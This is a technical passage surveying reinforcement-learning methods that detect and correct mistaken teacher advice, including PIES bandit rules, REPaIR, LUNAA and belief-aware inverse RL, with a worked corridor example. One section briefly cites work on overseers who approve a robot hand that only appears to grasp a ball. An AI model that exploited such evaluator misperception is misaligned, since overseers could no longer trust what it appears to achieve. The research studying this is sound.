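*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaces the fixed schedule with a choice at the start of each episode. The learner can follow Q, which it learns from the task reward, or Φ, which it learns from the advice. At the end of the episode, it observes the resulting return. This is a two-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts.

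Ordinary bandit rules assume that each option's average reward stays the same. But following Q earns little at first, because the learner has not yet learned the task, while following the advice may earn a modest reward at once. Satsangi and Behboudian simulated this with one option that always gave an average reward of 0.5 and another that started at zero and improved by 0.01 each time the learner chose it, up to a ceiling of 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 or 0.95.

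With the highest ceiling, the improving option needs about 100 tries before its average payout passes 0.5. A learner that takes the better-looking option except for a random choice one time in ten would try the other option only once in 20 episodes. It would need about 2,000 episodes to switch, but the simulation lasted 1,000. In the experiment, the ε-greedy rule did stay with the constant option.

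They proposed three rules that give Q more time to learn. Lazy PIES (LPIES) chooses at random between Q and the advice until the average return from following the advice falls below the average from following Q. It then stops using the advice permanently.

Racing PIES (RPIES) also chooses at random, but it compares the returns each option could still earn in the remaining episodes. To get an upper bound, it fits a small neural network to each option's past returns, with weights constrained so that the predicted return can only rise with practice, and adds a margin for chance. The lower bound is the past average minus a margin, because if returns only rise, the future average must be at least as high as the past average. RPIES drops the advice when the advice's upper bound falls below Q's lower bound, and it never drops Q.

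With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the margin after n tries is

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance of error. Returns in the corridor run from −20 to 15, so the 12-point gap between the two walks becomes about 0.34. With δ at 0.05, even a learner with perfect estimates of both walks would need 63 tries of each before the bounds separated.

Upper-confidence-bound PIES (UPIES) keeps both options available. In each episode, it follows the option with the higher score, which is the option's average prediction plus √(2 ln N / n), where N is the number of episodes so far and n is the number of times the learner has chosen that option. The second term grows while an option is not chosen, and the rising prediction for Q raises its score before Q has made the predicted progress.

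In the simulation, UPIES picked the better option at all four ceilings. It earned least at a ceiling of 0.25, where it kept practising the improving option until it predicted with confidence that the option could not reach 0.5. A version without the rising-only constraint did much worse whenever a run of low returns made its predictions slope downwards.

Satsangi and Behboudian then tested a setup that closely resembles a distractor goal. A SARSA learner starts in one corner of a 20-by-20 grid. Reaching the opposite corner earns 100 points, each move subtracts 0.1, and an episode lasts at most 2,000 moves. The adviser gives a reward of 0.1 for every move east, which leads to a corner that is worth only 5 points and also ends the episode. Going straight to that corner earns about 3 points, as in the corridor, while going straight to the goal earns about 96.

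The ε-greedy rule kept following the advice, which quickly led to the small reward. UPIES found the best policy almost as soon as a learner with no adviser. RPIES found it later because it was cautious about dropping the advice. The paper shows these speeds as learning curves without giving numbers, and it leaves LPIES out of this comparison. LPIES uses plain averages, which could be a handicap here. If the learner runs out of time while following Q in an early episode, it loses 200 points and then needs three perfect runs to bring the average back above 3.

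This is encouraging evidence because the adviser had one fixed wrong target, and that target gave a reward. But the adviser was less misleading than the corridor teacher, since half of the moves on the shortest route to the true goal also go east. The true goal's net reward was also about 32 times the distractor's, compared with five times in the corridor. The best result only matched learning without advice.

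When the advice was good, rewarding moves east or south, learners using any of the three rules learned faster than one without advice. When the advice was bad, rewarding moves west or north, the LPIES learner dropped it from the start, and the other two recovered after a slight delay. UPIES was also the fastest of the three at learning to balance a pole with advice from a nearly trained program.

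### When returns fall

RPIES and UPIES rely on two assumptions that Satsangi and Behboudian themselves call strong. One is that an option's expected return never falls as the learner practises it. Forbes and colleagues' Montezuma's Revenge result and the late collapse of the mountain-car learners both go against this assumption.

The damage from a temporary fall in returns depends on whether the teacher has the right goal. If the goal is wrong, a misjudged comparison delays the learner but doesn't stop it from reaching the true goal, because RPIES and LPIES never drop Q. If the goal is right, a short run of bad returns could lead either rule to drop the advice permanently. The prediction in UPIES cannot slope downwards, so it would be slow to reflect an option that was getting permanently worse.

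The other assumption is that the return from following Q does not depend on how often the learner has followed the advice. But these methods speed up learning because the advised episodes also train Q, which helps when a good teacher leads the learner to the goal. Each episode advised by the corridor teacher trains Q further on the distractor and never on position 7, so a learner that starts by following the advice may make Q worse.

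### Flawed advice from language models

Language models can now write advice easily, and several papers from 2026 describe methods that allow for mistakes in it. *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a language model's guidance to the learner's advantage estimates and leaves the reward unchanged. The guidance comes from a graph of subgoals built from the learner's own attempts and occasional answers from the model. Its influence becomes negligible once the learner's policy is better than the guidance, so the method doesn't need a fixed schedule like that of PIES. But a corridor learner that earned 3 points by obeying would not yet have a better policy than the guidance, so the guidance would still influence it.

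In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 write small programs that recommend actions in grid puzzles. In their main test of flawed advice, the learner had to fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room. The researchers damaged the program for this task by replacing one or two of its eight skills with random actions. A deep Q-network without advice earned almost no reward.

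They used the damaged programs to prepare a network before it began training on the task. In both versions of the method, the learner also followed the program in 25 per cent of its moves at first, and this fell to 2.5 per cent over the first fifth of training.

In the direct version, the network learned the program's choice of actions from the program's successful episodes. When one skill was random, returns started high, collapsed to almost zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps, and then recovered to about 0.4–0.7 by 2 million steps. Kadkol and Wong attribute the collapse to new training that overwrote the imitated behaviour before the learner could make up for the missing skill.

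The other version, value warmstart, teaches the network how promising each situation is for a learner that imitates the program. It then gives every action in a given situation the same starting value, so the learner has no initial preference for the program's choices. Returns rose without a collapse and reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps for most programs with one random skill. Recovery was slowest when the search for the box was random. When both that search and the walk to the door were random, returns levelled off at about 0.6.

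Wiewiora's result implies that, for a learner that stores its values in a simple table, setting each action's initial value to its state's value would be equivalent to potential-based shaping with that state value as the potential. The program's mistakes can therefore delay such a learner without changing its best policy.

The corridor would still be a harder test, because random skills do not lead the learner toward a rival goal and the intact skills still led to the box. Under a program that always walks left, position s has a value of 5 − s, which is 4 at position 1 and −1 at position 6. Value warmstart would therefore begin with its lowest estimate at position 6, one step from the 20 points. The direct version would keep every trip to the distractor as a success, because it retains any episode with a return above zero.

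*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies when a language model's advice is worth requesting, using two small Qwen2.5 models as advisers. Some trials replace a set fraction of the answers with plausible wrong actions. Others test for misconceptions by repeating or rewording a question after a wrong answer to see whether the model makes the same mistake. If it does, its repeated answers add as little as the corridor teacher's repeated labels.

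### Reaching the better goal at least once

All these guarantees take the task reward as given, so they offer no protection if it contains the teacher's mistake.

They also need the learner to explore enough. The proof for ADOPS includes this requirement by assuming that training ends only at "stable" policies, which no change of action in a single state would improve. Always going left is not stable, because a step right from position 6 earns 19 points while going left earns −1. But a learner that never visits position 6 cannot make that improvement. At position 2, it estimates that a step right is worth 2 points less than going left. The task reward and the labels then appear to agree, so ADOPS would leave the labels unchanged.

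The bandit rules have the same weakness. If the learner has never reached position 7, following Q and following the advice can both earn 3 points, so the learner can't tell by comparing their returns that it is missing anything.

The learner in Satsangi and Behboudian's grid had some help with this because its value estimates started high. Optimistic estimates make untried actions look attractive, so a learner keeps trying them until experience lowers their values. Suppose a Q-learner in the corridor starts with every estimate at 20. Its updates never push an estimate below the action's true value under the best policy. At position 1, the estimate for left will sink towards 4, while the estimate for right will stay at 14 or more. Once the learner acts on Q alone, it cannot settle at the distractor, no matter how long the teacher has led it there.

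This works only if the designer starts the estimates high enough. A designer who shared the teacher's belief might think 5 was the largest prize and start every estimate there. The learner could then settle for the distractor without ever reaching position 7.

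## Finding out from results where the teacher is wrong

A learner that fades out its teacher's advice on a schedule loses good advice as fast as bad. That is a waste if the teacher is wrong only in some places, as the mirror teacher is at positions 5 and 6. The learner could instead check each label against the returns that followed it. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues designed REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources) to do this. It filters the teacher's labels before they reach an ordinary interactive learner, keeping, dropping or reversing each one.

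### Keep, drop or reverse

REPaIR judges labels by the task reward from a whole episode, because single rewards reveal little when most moves earn the same.

1. During an episode, the learner records each state, action and label, and adds up its reward.
2. At the end of the episode, it looks up each of these combinations in a table of best returns. If the episode's return is higher than the entry, it replaces the entry.
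3. It then rescales each combination's best return, B, to lie between 0 and 1, where B_min and B_max are the lowest and highest entries in the table:

 x = (B − B_min) / (B_max − B_min)

4. Trust in the label is x if the label is praise and 1 − x if it is criticism.
5. If trust is at or above an upper threshold, the learner keeps the label. If trust is at or below a lower threshold, it reverses the label. In between, it replaces the label with zero.

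The reasoning is that an action cannot be disastrous if it was part of a high-scoring episode, so praise for it is plausible but criticism is not. The designer chooses the two thresholds for each task and learning algorithm but does not need to know how often the teacher is wrong. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used thresholds of 0.05 and 0.35 for policy shaping. They used 0.05 and 0.85 for TAMER-P, which follows the teacher's predicted approval with probability p and its own Q-values otherwise.

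### One success in the corridor

Suppose that in its first episode the corridor learner wandered between positions 2 and 5 until its 20 moves ran out, for a return of −20. Since then it has followed the teacher straight to position 0, for a return of 3. The returns in the table range from −20 to 3, and the best return for "left from 2" is 3, so trust in the teacher's praise for that step is 23/23 = 1. The learner has stepped right from position 2 only in the failed episode, so trust in the criticism of that step is also 1, and REPaIR keeps both wrong labels.

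Now the learner walks straight to position 7 once and earns 15. The best return for "right from 2" is now 15, so trust in the criticism of that move falls to 0, and REPaIR turns the criticism into praise. The next time the learner walks straight left, REPaIR recalculates trust in the praise for the step left as (3 + 20)/(15 + 20) = 23/35, or about 0.66. Whether the learner still accepts that praise depends on the thresholds.

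| Label at position 2 | Best return | Trust | Policy-shaping thresholds | TAMER-P thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before the learner finds position 7* | | | | |
| Praise for left | 3 | 1 | keep | keep |
| Criticism of right | −20 | 1 | keep | keep |
| *After one direct success* | | | | |
| Praise for left | 3 | 0.66 | keep | drop |
| Criticism of right | 15 | 0 | reverse | reverse |
| *After a success that began with a step left* | | | | |
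| Praise for left | 13 | 0.94 | keep | keep |

The last row shows a weakness in the formula. Suppose the learner steps left to position 1, then turns around and walks to position 7. This takes seven moves and earns 13. The step left wasted two points, but trust in the teacher's praise for it rises to 33/35 because the episode as a whole scored very well. REPaIR credits every move in an episode for the result, including moves the learner had to undo.

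More experience corrects this only partly. Once the learner has tried everything, the best return is 15 for a step right from positions 2 to 6 and 13 for a step left from the same positions. The lowest entry is 3, for the step from position 1 into the distractor. Trust in the praise for left is therefore 0 at position 1 but 10/12, or 0.83, at positions 2 to 6. With TAMER-P's thresholds, the learner narrowly drops the praise at positions 2 to 6, but with the policy-shaping thresholds it keeps that praise indefinitely. The damage is limited because the learner now also turns the criticism of going right into praise. If the two actions have equal numbers of labels, the praise cancels and the learner chooses by Q-values.

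Labels from before the discovery may take longer to undo. The published algorithm revises the labels of the latest episode, and its description does not mention recounting older ones. If older labels are not recounted, a policy-shaping learner that had already counted five criticisms of a step to the right would need five reversed criticisms to return to neutral.

The same table of returns can also make REPaIR reject a good teacher. Suppose the teacher has the true goal in mind, but the learner has so far only run out of time or reached position 0. The teacher's praise for moving right from position 2 would have trust 0, because that step has only led to −20. Its criticism of moving left would also have trust 0, because that step has led to the best return so far. REPaIR would reverse both, giving the learner the same feedback as the corridor teacher. But a learner that listened to a good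 teacher from the start would probably reach position 7 before this could happen.

### Bins, boxes and a cup

In the simulated bin task, the learner had to place four objects in one bin and two in the other, then end the task. It earned 100 points for ending the task correctly, lost 10 for ending it in any other state, and lost 1 for every other move. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues varied the share of states with correct feedback and averaged the results of 30 trials of 100 episodes at each share.

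They added REPaIR to policy shaping, TAMER-P and TAMER-W, which adds the teacher's predicted approval to the Q-values with a weight w. The versions with REPaIR always used a trust setting of 0.8. To test what happens when a designer does not know how good the teacher is, the researchers compared each one with ten versions without REPaIR. The trust settings of these ten ranged from very low to very high. The table shows the percentage of the ten settings against which REPaIR did significantly better, about the same, and significantly worse.

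| States with correct feedback | TAMER-P | TAMER-W | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 / 10 / 20 | 70 / 10 / 20 | 50 / 10 / 40 |
| 20% | 70 / 10 / 20 | 70 / 20 / 10 | 60 / 40 / 0 |
| 40% | 80 / 20 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 60 / 40 | 30 / 30 / 40 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| 80% | 0 / 60 / 40 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| 100% | 30 / 20 / 50 | 10 / 30 / 60 | 60 / 10 / 30 |

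REPaIR helped most when 40 per cent of the states had correct feedback, because no single trust setting suits the whole task in that case. It helped the two TAMER methods least when the feedback was perfect, where it did worse than half of the TAMER-P settings and 60 per cent of the TAMER-W settings. REPaIR drops or reverses some correct labels, so it gains less from a perfect teacher than a learner that trusts the teacher completely.

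According to the paper, REPaIR matched or improved performance at 83 per cent of the feedback levels for the TAMER methods and at every level for policy shaping. A level counts as a success if REPaIR did no worse than most of the ten settings, so TAMER-P at 60 per cent counts even though REPaIR beat none of the settings there and lost to four. The TAMER comparisons are also weak evidence about fading advice, because p and w shrank by only 0.01 per cent per episode, or about 1 per cent over the whole experiment.

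REPaIR beat a Q-learner that had no teacher only when the feedback was fairly good. TAMER-P with REPaIR beat the Q-learner when at least 80 per cent of the states had correct feedback, and the other two beat it at 60 per cent or more. The paper reports no such gain when the teacher was always wrong, even though reversing every label would have made the feedback perfect.

The errors fell in randomly chosen states and did not promote one wrong goal, which probably made the task easier for REPaIR. Random errors leave stretches of correct feedback that can help the learner reach the true goal and find out how high a good return is, whereas a teacher with a distractor goal can be wrong along the whole route.

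In the robot test, an arm moved above a 4-by-4 grid to find and grasp a cup, and a camera-based program gave it positive feedback for moving closer. This feedback could be wrong when the gripper hid the cup from the camera, which it did completely in a quarter of the positions and partly in another eighth. The task reward came from the gripper, which could not close fully if it was holding the cup. Over 40 episodes, the average area under the learning curve was 1,788.3 for policy shaping with REPaIR, 1,680.2 without it at C = 0.8 and 1,026.7 at C = 0.2. With five runs of each, the differences were not significant (p = 0.44).

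### Adding consistency and hesitation

Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, adapt REPaIR's comparison to action advice. Their algorithm, LUNAA, calculates three scores between 0 and 1 for each piece of advice in each state:

- Consistency depends on how often the teacher has given the same advice among the last ten pieces of advice in that state. It is 1 if the advice never varies, 0.8 if nine of the ten agree, and 0 if half or fewer do.
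- Retrospective optimality, or retro-optimality, is REPaIR's rescaled best return.
- The behavioural score estimates how certain the teacher is from their response time and facial movements.

Trust is the lowest of the three. LUNAA also has a "self-confidence" value that rises with the number of episodes, regardless of the state. The probability that the learner refuses advice is its self-confidence or 1 minus trust, whichever is higher.

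A corridor teacher who always advises left without hesitating scores 1 for both consistency and certainty, so the learner's trust depends only on retro-optimality. After one direct success, trust in "left" at position 2 is 0.66, and the learner refuses the advice about 34 per cent of the time. If it refused at that rate everywhere and stepped right whenever it refused, it would reach position 7 before position 0 in only about 1 attempt in 35, ignoring the limit on moves. Most of those successes would include some steps left, which would raise trust in the advice to as much as 0.94. With trust that high, the chance of reaching position 7 first falls to about 1 in 1.2 million. Success can therefore make a partly obedient learner more obedient, until its self-confidence rises enough for it to overrule the teacher.

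Another possible problem is that the published pseudocode stores each piece of advice before the learner decides whether to follow it. If the actual program did the same, a learner that refused to go left and walked straight to position 7 would credit the advice to go left with 15 points.

Scherf and colleagues tested LUNAA in a 4-by-5 grid with a simulated teacher who gave good advice in every state but one. When the bad advice in that state varied at random, LUNAA with only the first two scores learned significantly faster than both a learner without advice and one that used only rising self-confidence. When the bad advice was always "up", the two scores gave no detectable benefit over self-confidence alone (p = 0.605), and both methods were significantly slower than learning without advice.

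The wandering-success problem may explain this. In that grid, the learner gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for walking into a fire and lost 1 for each move. A learner that followed the bad advice once and then recovered would lose only a couple of points, so retro-optimality would stay close to 1.

The behavioural score restored the advantage in simulation, but Scherf and colleagues had programmed the teacher to look uncertain in about 95 per cent of the cases where its advice was wrong. If it looked certain in half of the cases where it was wrong, the learner did worse than with no advice. A confident teacher with the wrong goal would look certain nearly all the time.

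Their experiments with people were unusual in deliberately causing a false belief about the task. Twenty-eight participants advised a robot that was sorting objects into boxes. The objects and the box labels were blue or orange, but the correct box depended on weight, which only the robot could sense. Participants tended to give good advice about approaching and grasping objects, but much more wrong advice about where to put them.

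In the first part, participants never learned whether an object had gone into the right box. They often chose the wrong box, yet they answered slightly faster when choosing one than when giving other advice (medians of 1.60 and 1.81 seconds). A learner that treated fast answers as more reliable would have put the most trust in their worst advice. In the second part, participants saw the result of each episode and took longer to choose a box than to give other advice, so they seem to have hesitated only after they had a reason to doubt themselves.

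In a third experiment, participants knew that weight mattered but did not know the exact limits for each box. They took a median of 2.56 seconds to advise on unfamiliar objects and 1.17 seconds on familiar ones. Response time can therefore reveal doubt in people who know they are guessing. The facial measure did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice, and the researchers excluded seven bearded participants because the software could not track their faces well.

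When Scherf and colleagues replayed the recorded advice from the first two parts to new learners, LUNAA with only consistency and retro-optimality learned significantly faster than either comparison. This seems to conflict with the result for consistent bad advice in the grid. A likely explanation is that the robot's states included weight but not colour. A person who always sorted by colour would sometimes send heavy objects to one box and sometimes to the other, so a consistent mistake would look inconsistent to the robot. The corridor teacher's mistake would still look consistent, because the learner sees the same positions as the teacher.

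*Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2021) describes a learner that questions the timing of feedback instead. The learner builds towers of coloured blocks while a simulated teacher says things like "no, red blocks should be on blue blocks". The teacher sometimes misses a mistake or corrects it at the wrong time, so the learner allows that a correction may not refer to its latest move. It still treats the rule in the correction as part of the true goal. In the corridor, such a learner might be unsure which step the teacher was criticising, but it would still accept position 0 as the right destination.

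### Comparing the teacher with learned policies

An older approach compares the teacher with whole policies instead of single episodes. Sridharan (2011), in *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains*, has the learner first train several policies without human feedback and keep the N best. When feedback arrives, the learner builds a separate policy from it and measures how often that policy chooses the same actions as each of the others. The weight on human feedback is

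w = Σ (performance of policy i × its agreement with the human policy) / Σ (performance of policy i)

Suppose a corridor learner has three policies that all go left and earn 3. All three agree with the teacher, so w = 1. If one goes right instead and earns 15, the weight falls to (3 + 3 + 0)/(3 + 3 + 15), or about 0.29. If all three go right, the weight falls to 0. It cannot become negative, so a learner using this method can ignore a teacher but cannot learn to do the opposite of what the teacher wants.

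This helps because the teacher has no part in training the policies used for comparison, so the corridor teacher could not keep them away from position 7. But the learner must be able to find good policies alone, and it must store all N of them. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues criticise the amount of memory this takes. Sridharan also suggests using plentiful human feedback to set the weight on the task reward. With the corridor teacher, that would lower the weight, even though the task reward is the only correct signal.

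Sridharan tested the method with four non-experts. In Tetris, they gave feedback about twice per game, and the learner cleared significantly more lines than one without feedback or one that reduced the weight on feedback after every game. In a soccer game where three players try to keep the ball from two opponents, participants deliberately made about a tenth of their feedback wrong, but the learner still kept the ball longer than one without feedback. The participants knew what the learner was supposed to achieve, and their errors were occasional.

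Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, base the decision to listen on how well the learner predicts its own rewards. A component called the arbiter chooses between a random action, the teacher's advice and the action preferred by a deep Q-network. The probability that it consults the teacher depends on the network's current prediction error, or loss, l, relative to the highest loss so far:

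p = 1 / (1 − ½ ln(l / l_max))

The learner always consults the teacher when the loss is at its peak, and still does so about 30 per cent of the time when the loss has fallen to 1 per cent of that peak. But the loss can be low even when the learner's policy is bad. A learner that had only ever walked left could predict its 3 points perfectly, so it would gradually stop consulting the teacher and keep walking left.

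Lin and colleagues reduce this risk by making the learner act at random for the first 600 training episodes. In the corridor, this early exploration would protect the learner more than the formula for listening to the teacher. A random walk from position 2 reaches position 7 within 20 moves about 22 per cent of the time, so the learner could expect about 130 successes before it took any advice. If it then followed the teacher on 30 per cent of its moves and stepped right on the rest, it would reach position 7 first in about 82 per cent of attempts.

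Their tests used mazes in a copy of Minecraft, with 100 points for picking up an object and a penalty of 1 per step. With accurate advice, the learner found the best policy faster than an unaided learner in a hard maze but gained nothing in an easy one. When the advice was right only half the time, it performed about as well as the unaided learner. Lin and colleagues tried a second check, which relies less on the teacher when the teacher and the network often disagree. It slightly slowed learning with accurate advice and seemed to cancel the benefit of less accurate advice, and they were unsure whether it helped at all. The simulated teacher's mistakes were random, and Lin and colleagues claim a benefit only for teachers who are right more than half the time.

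### The better result has to come first

These comparisons can expose a mistaken teacher only after the learner has experienced something better than the teacher's goal. Scherf and colleagues make this point about retro-optimality, which becomes useful only once the learner has found a higher reward than the advice leads to. Trust can also be low for other reasons, such as a failed episode in REPaIR or a falling loss in Lin's method, but in those cases it is not reliable evidence about the teacher.

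*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip (2026)* describes a similar dependence in a learner with several experts and no separate task reward. The method estimates a reward function from the experts' preferences and gives each expert a trust value. It follows an expert's preferences if the value is positive, ignores them if it is zero, and reverses them if it is negative. The value tends to rise when the expert's preferences agree with the estimated reward. If that estimate converges on the opposite of the true reward, the method trusts the adversarial experts and reverses the preferences of the reliable ones. REPaIR makes the same mistake with a correct teacher when the distractor is the best result in its table.

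The learner can get the missing experience by ignoring its teacher at the beginning, as it does in Lin's method. In the corridor, ten episodes of random steps have about a 92 per cent chance of reaching position 7 at least once. A larger task could need far more episodes, since random steps rarely reach a distant goal.

How the learner succeeds also matters. Only about one in seven of the random walks that reach position 7 in time goes straight there. The others include at least one step that the teacher would praise, and REPaIR gives that praise part of the credit for the success. To tell useful steps from wasted ones, the learner has to compare what happens after each action from the same position, which it can do with its Q-values once it has explored enough.

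## Recovering the goal without a task reward

A learner needs a task reward to compare the two ends of the corridor using Q-values. Without one, the teacher is its only source of information about the goal. To recover, the learner must then work out what the teacher wants, which may differ from what the teacher endorses.

Suppose again that the teacher wants the robot to recharge at a dock. The dock is at position 7, but the teacher thinks it is at position 0, where there is only a waste bin. Reaching the dock is worth 20 points to the teacher, reaching the bin is worth 0, and each move is worth −1. The learner can see both objects but does not know which one the teacher wants.

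### Inferring wants and beliefs together

To infer preferences, beliefs and biases together, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* treats each combination of them as a possible person. The method calculates how probable the observed actions would be for each possible person, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

In one example, someone walks to a vegetarian cafe by a longer route than necessary. The shorter route passes a donut shop, and a noodle shop in the area is closed. The walker may be avoiding the temptation of donuts, may be erratic, or may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. With this last explanation, inferences about the walker's beliefs and preferences depend on each other. If the walker was confident that the noodle shop was open, the route is most probable for someone who likes noodles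 a lot, but if the walker knew that it was closed, the route gives no evidence about whether they like noodles.

The option a person chooses most often may therefore not be the one they value most. When a simulated walker ended up at a donut shop twice and at the cafe once, the model still gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe. People make similar inferences. When 120 participants rated explanations of two such walks, they favoured the explanation that the walker gave in to temptation for one and avoided it for the other.

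The method needs a list of possible teachers that includes the real one, a rule for how each of them plans, and a starting probability for each. In the corridor, the answer depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose that 98 per cent of teachers want the dock, 2 per cent want the bin, and 5 per cent of each group mix up the two objects. A teacher who points left either wants the dock and is mistaken (0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049) or wants the bin and is right (0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019). The odds are about 2.6 to 1 that the teacher is mistaken, so the dock is the better guess even though every label points away from it. If only 90 per cent of teachers want the dock, the odds are about 2.1 to 1 that this one wants the bin. More labels would not help, because both kinds of teacher give the same ones.

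### Learning a person's mistake from tasks with known goals

The learner could get better evidence about the teacher's beliefs from tasks whose goals it already knows. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people who are wrong about dynamics, meaning how their actions change the world. Its method takes a person's actions on several tasks with known rewards and searches for the mistaken dynamics under which those actions would have been close to optimal. It can then allow for that mistake when inferring what the person wants on a new task.

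One known task is rarely enough to infer what a person believes their actions do. If they are trying to reach a single target, a belief that every action leads straight there would explain anything they do. Several different targets rule this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person had only mixed up the controls, so that any result they expected from an action was one that some action could really produce.

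They tested the method in a grid world with simulated users whose beliefs about the dynamics were wrong. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, could not recover the users' rewards when it assumed that they understood the dynamics. It succeeded when it used the beliefs that the new method had learned. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, as expected, since preferences are hard to separate from errors.

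Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a spacecraft. Their actions suited a slower game than the real one. The program replaced each command with the action that would best produce the result the player seemed to expect. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. These results suggest the program had captured something about the players' beliefs. However, the help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might make landing easier whatever a player believes.

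The method assumes that the program has an accurate model of the dynamics, that the person's beliefs stay the same, and that the person acts nearly optimally given those beliefs. It also assumes that the person and the program have the same goal in each training task. A corridor teacher who confused the left and right controls would reveal this on any task with an agreed target. But the dock teacher understands the controls and is wrong only about where the dock is. If the designer used "go to the dock" as a training task, the teacher would steer left when the dock was on the right. The program would infer that the teacher had confused the controls, and might then misinterpret correct commands on later tasks.

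### Correcting for what the teacher thinks happened

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) considers evaluators who misread what an AI system has done. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that knew they thought the hand had grasped the ball could treat their approval as approval of grasping.

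The theory describes each attempt by a set of features, such as whether the robot reached the dock and how many moves it made. The person puts a value on each feature, and the same values determine both the true return and the feedback:

true return = Σ (actual amount of the feature × its value)

feedback = Σ (believed amount of the feature × its value)

Suppose the corridor teacher rates whole walks without seeing how they end, and gives 18 points to the walk straight left and −5 to the walk straight right. A learner that took these ratings at face value would go left. But if the learner knew that the teacher believes the dock is on the left, it would treat 18 as the rating for two moves that reach the dock, and −5 as the rating for five moves that don't. Each move is then worth −1, and the dock is worth 20. Since the dock is actually on the right, the left walk is worth −2 and the right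 walk 15, so the learner goes right.

If the teacher had rated only the left walk, the learner could not have determined both values, because a dock worth 18 and moves with no penalty would have fitted the rating equally well. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the believed features of the rated attempts linearly span all the feature combinations that can really occur.

The calculation requires knowing what the teacher believes about each attempt, which the basic theory assumes is known. Lang and Forré relax this requirement. The learner can use different features from the teacher's if it can translate them linearly into the teacher's features in a way that matches the teacher's beliefs. They suggest that large pretrained AI models could supply such features, but their work is theoretical and they do not test this.

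### The cost of a wrong model of the teacher

A wrong assumption about the teacher's beliefs can be as harmful as ignoring them. If the teacher in the last example had known where both objects were and had valued the bin at 20 points, the ratings would have been the same, so the learner would still have walked to the dock. The teacher would have got −5 points instead of 18.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) study the effect of a different wrong assumption, about whether the person is trying to teach. A literal person simply does the task, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach the robot. In their example, a robot watches a person to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A literal person would take the pavement half the time even if grass were allowed, so the evidence favours grass being forbidden by only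 2 to 1. A pedagogic person would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed. A robot that expects teaching therefore becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is unjustified if the person was being literal.

Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ the robots that expect each of them, and U the payoff that person and robot share. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

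The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the person it expects. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does. Wrongly assuming that a person is teaching is therefore never better than wrongly assuming that they aren't.

Milli and Dragan then tested the models on demonstrations by 60 people in a grid world with three colours of tile, each either safe or costing 2 points. Some participants were only trying to score points, while others knew that another person would learn from their demonstration. As the theory predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with people who were only trying to score points than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But even when people were trying to teach, it did slightly, though not significantly, worse than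 the literal robot. Milli and Dragan found evidence that this was partly because people vary in how pedagogic they are. Letting the robot estimate how pedagogic each person was made no difference. They also show that a model which predicts people's actions better can be worse at inferring their goals.

The ranking does not carry over to a teacher with a distractor goal, because it relies on the person's efforts to teach being helpful. A corridor teacher who tries harder to be clear about position 0 makes even a literal learner more certain of the wrong goal. The point about prediction still applies, because a learner could predict every label from the dock teacher correctly by assuming that the teacher wants the bin.

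### Noticing that no goal fits

The right explanation may also be missing from the ones a learner considers. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) consider a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from a person's pushes. Suppose the person wants the arm to stay further away from them, but the robot only keeps track of its height above the table. If a push away from the person also lowers the arm slightly, the robot wrongly learns to stay closer to the table.

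Their remedy is to ask whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change that the robot noticed. The robot calculates the smallest push, u\*, that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about. It compares this with the actual push, u:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. A high β̂ suggests that the person meant to change something the robot's model includes. In a simplified two-dimensional version, suppose someone pushes with 5 units of force sideways and 1 unit down. A push of 1 unit straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, so β̂ is 2/(2 × (26 − 1)) = 0.04. If the person instead pushes 5 units down and 1 sideways, β̂ is 2/(2 × (26 − 25)) = 1.

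The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the correction is relevant, using example corrections already known to be relevant or irrelevant. It learns fully from a correction that is certainly relevant, partially from one that might be, and not at all from one that is certainly irrelevant.

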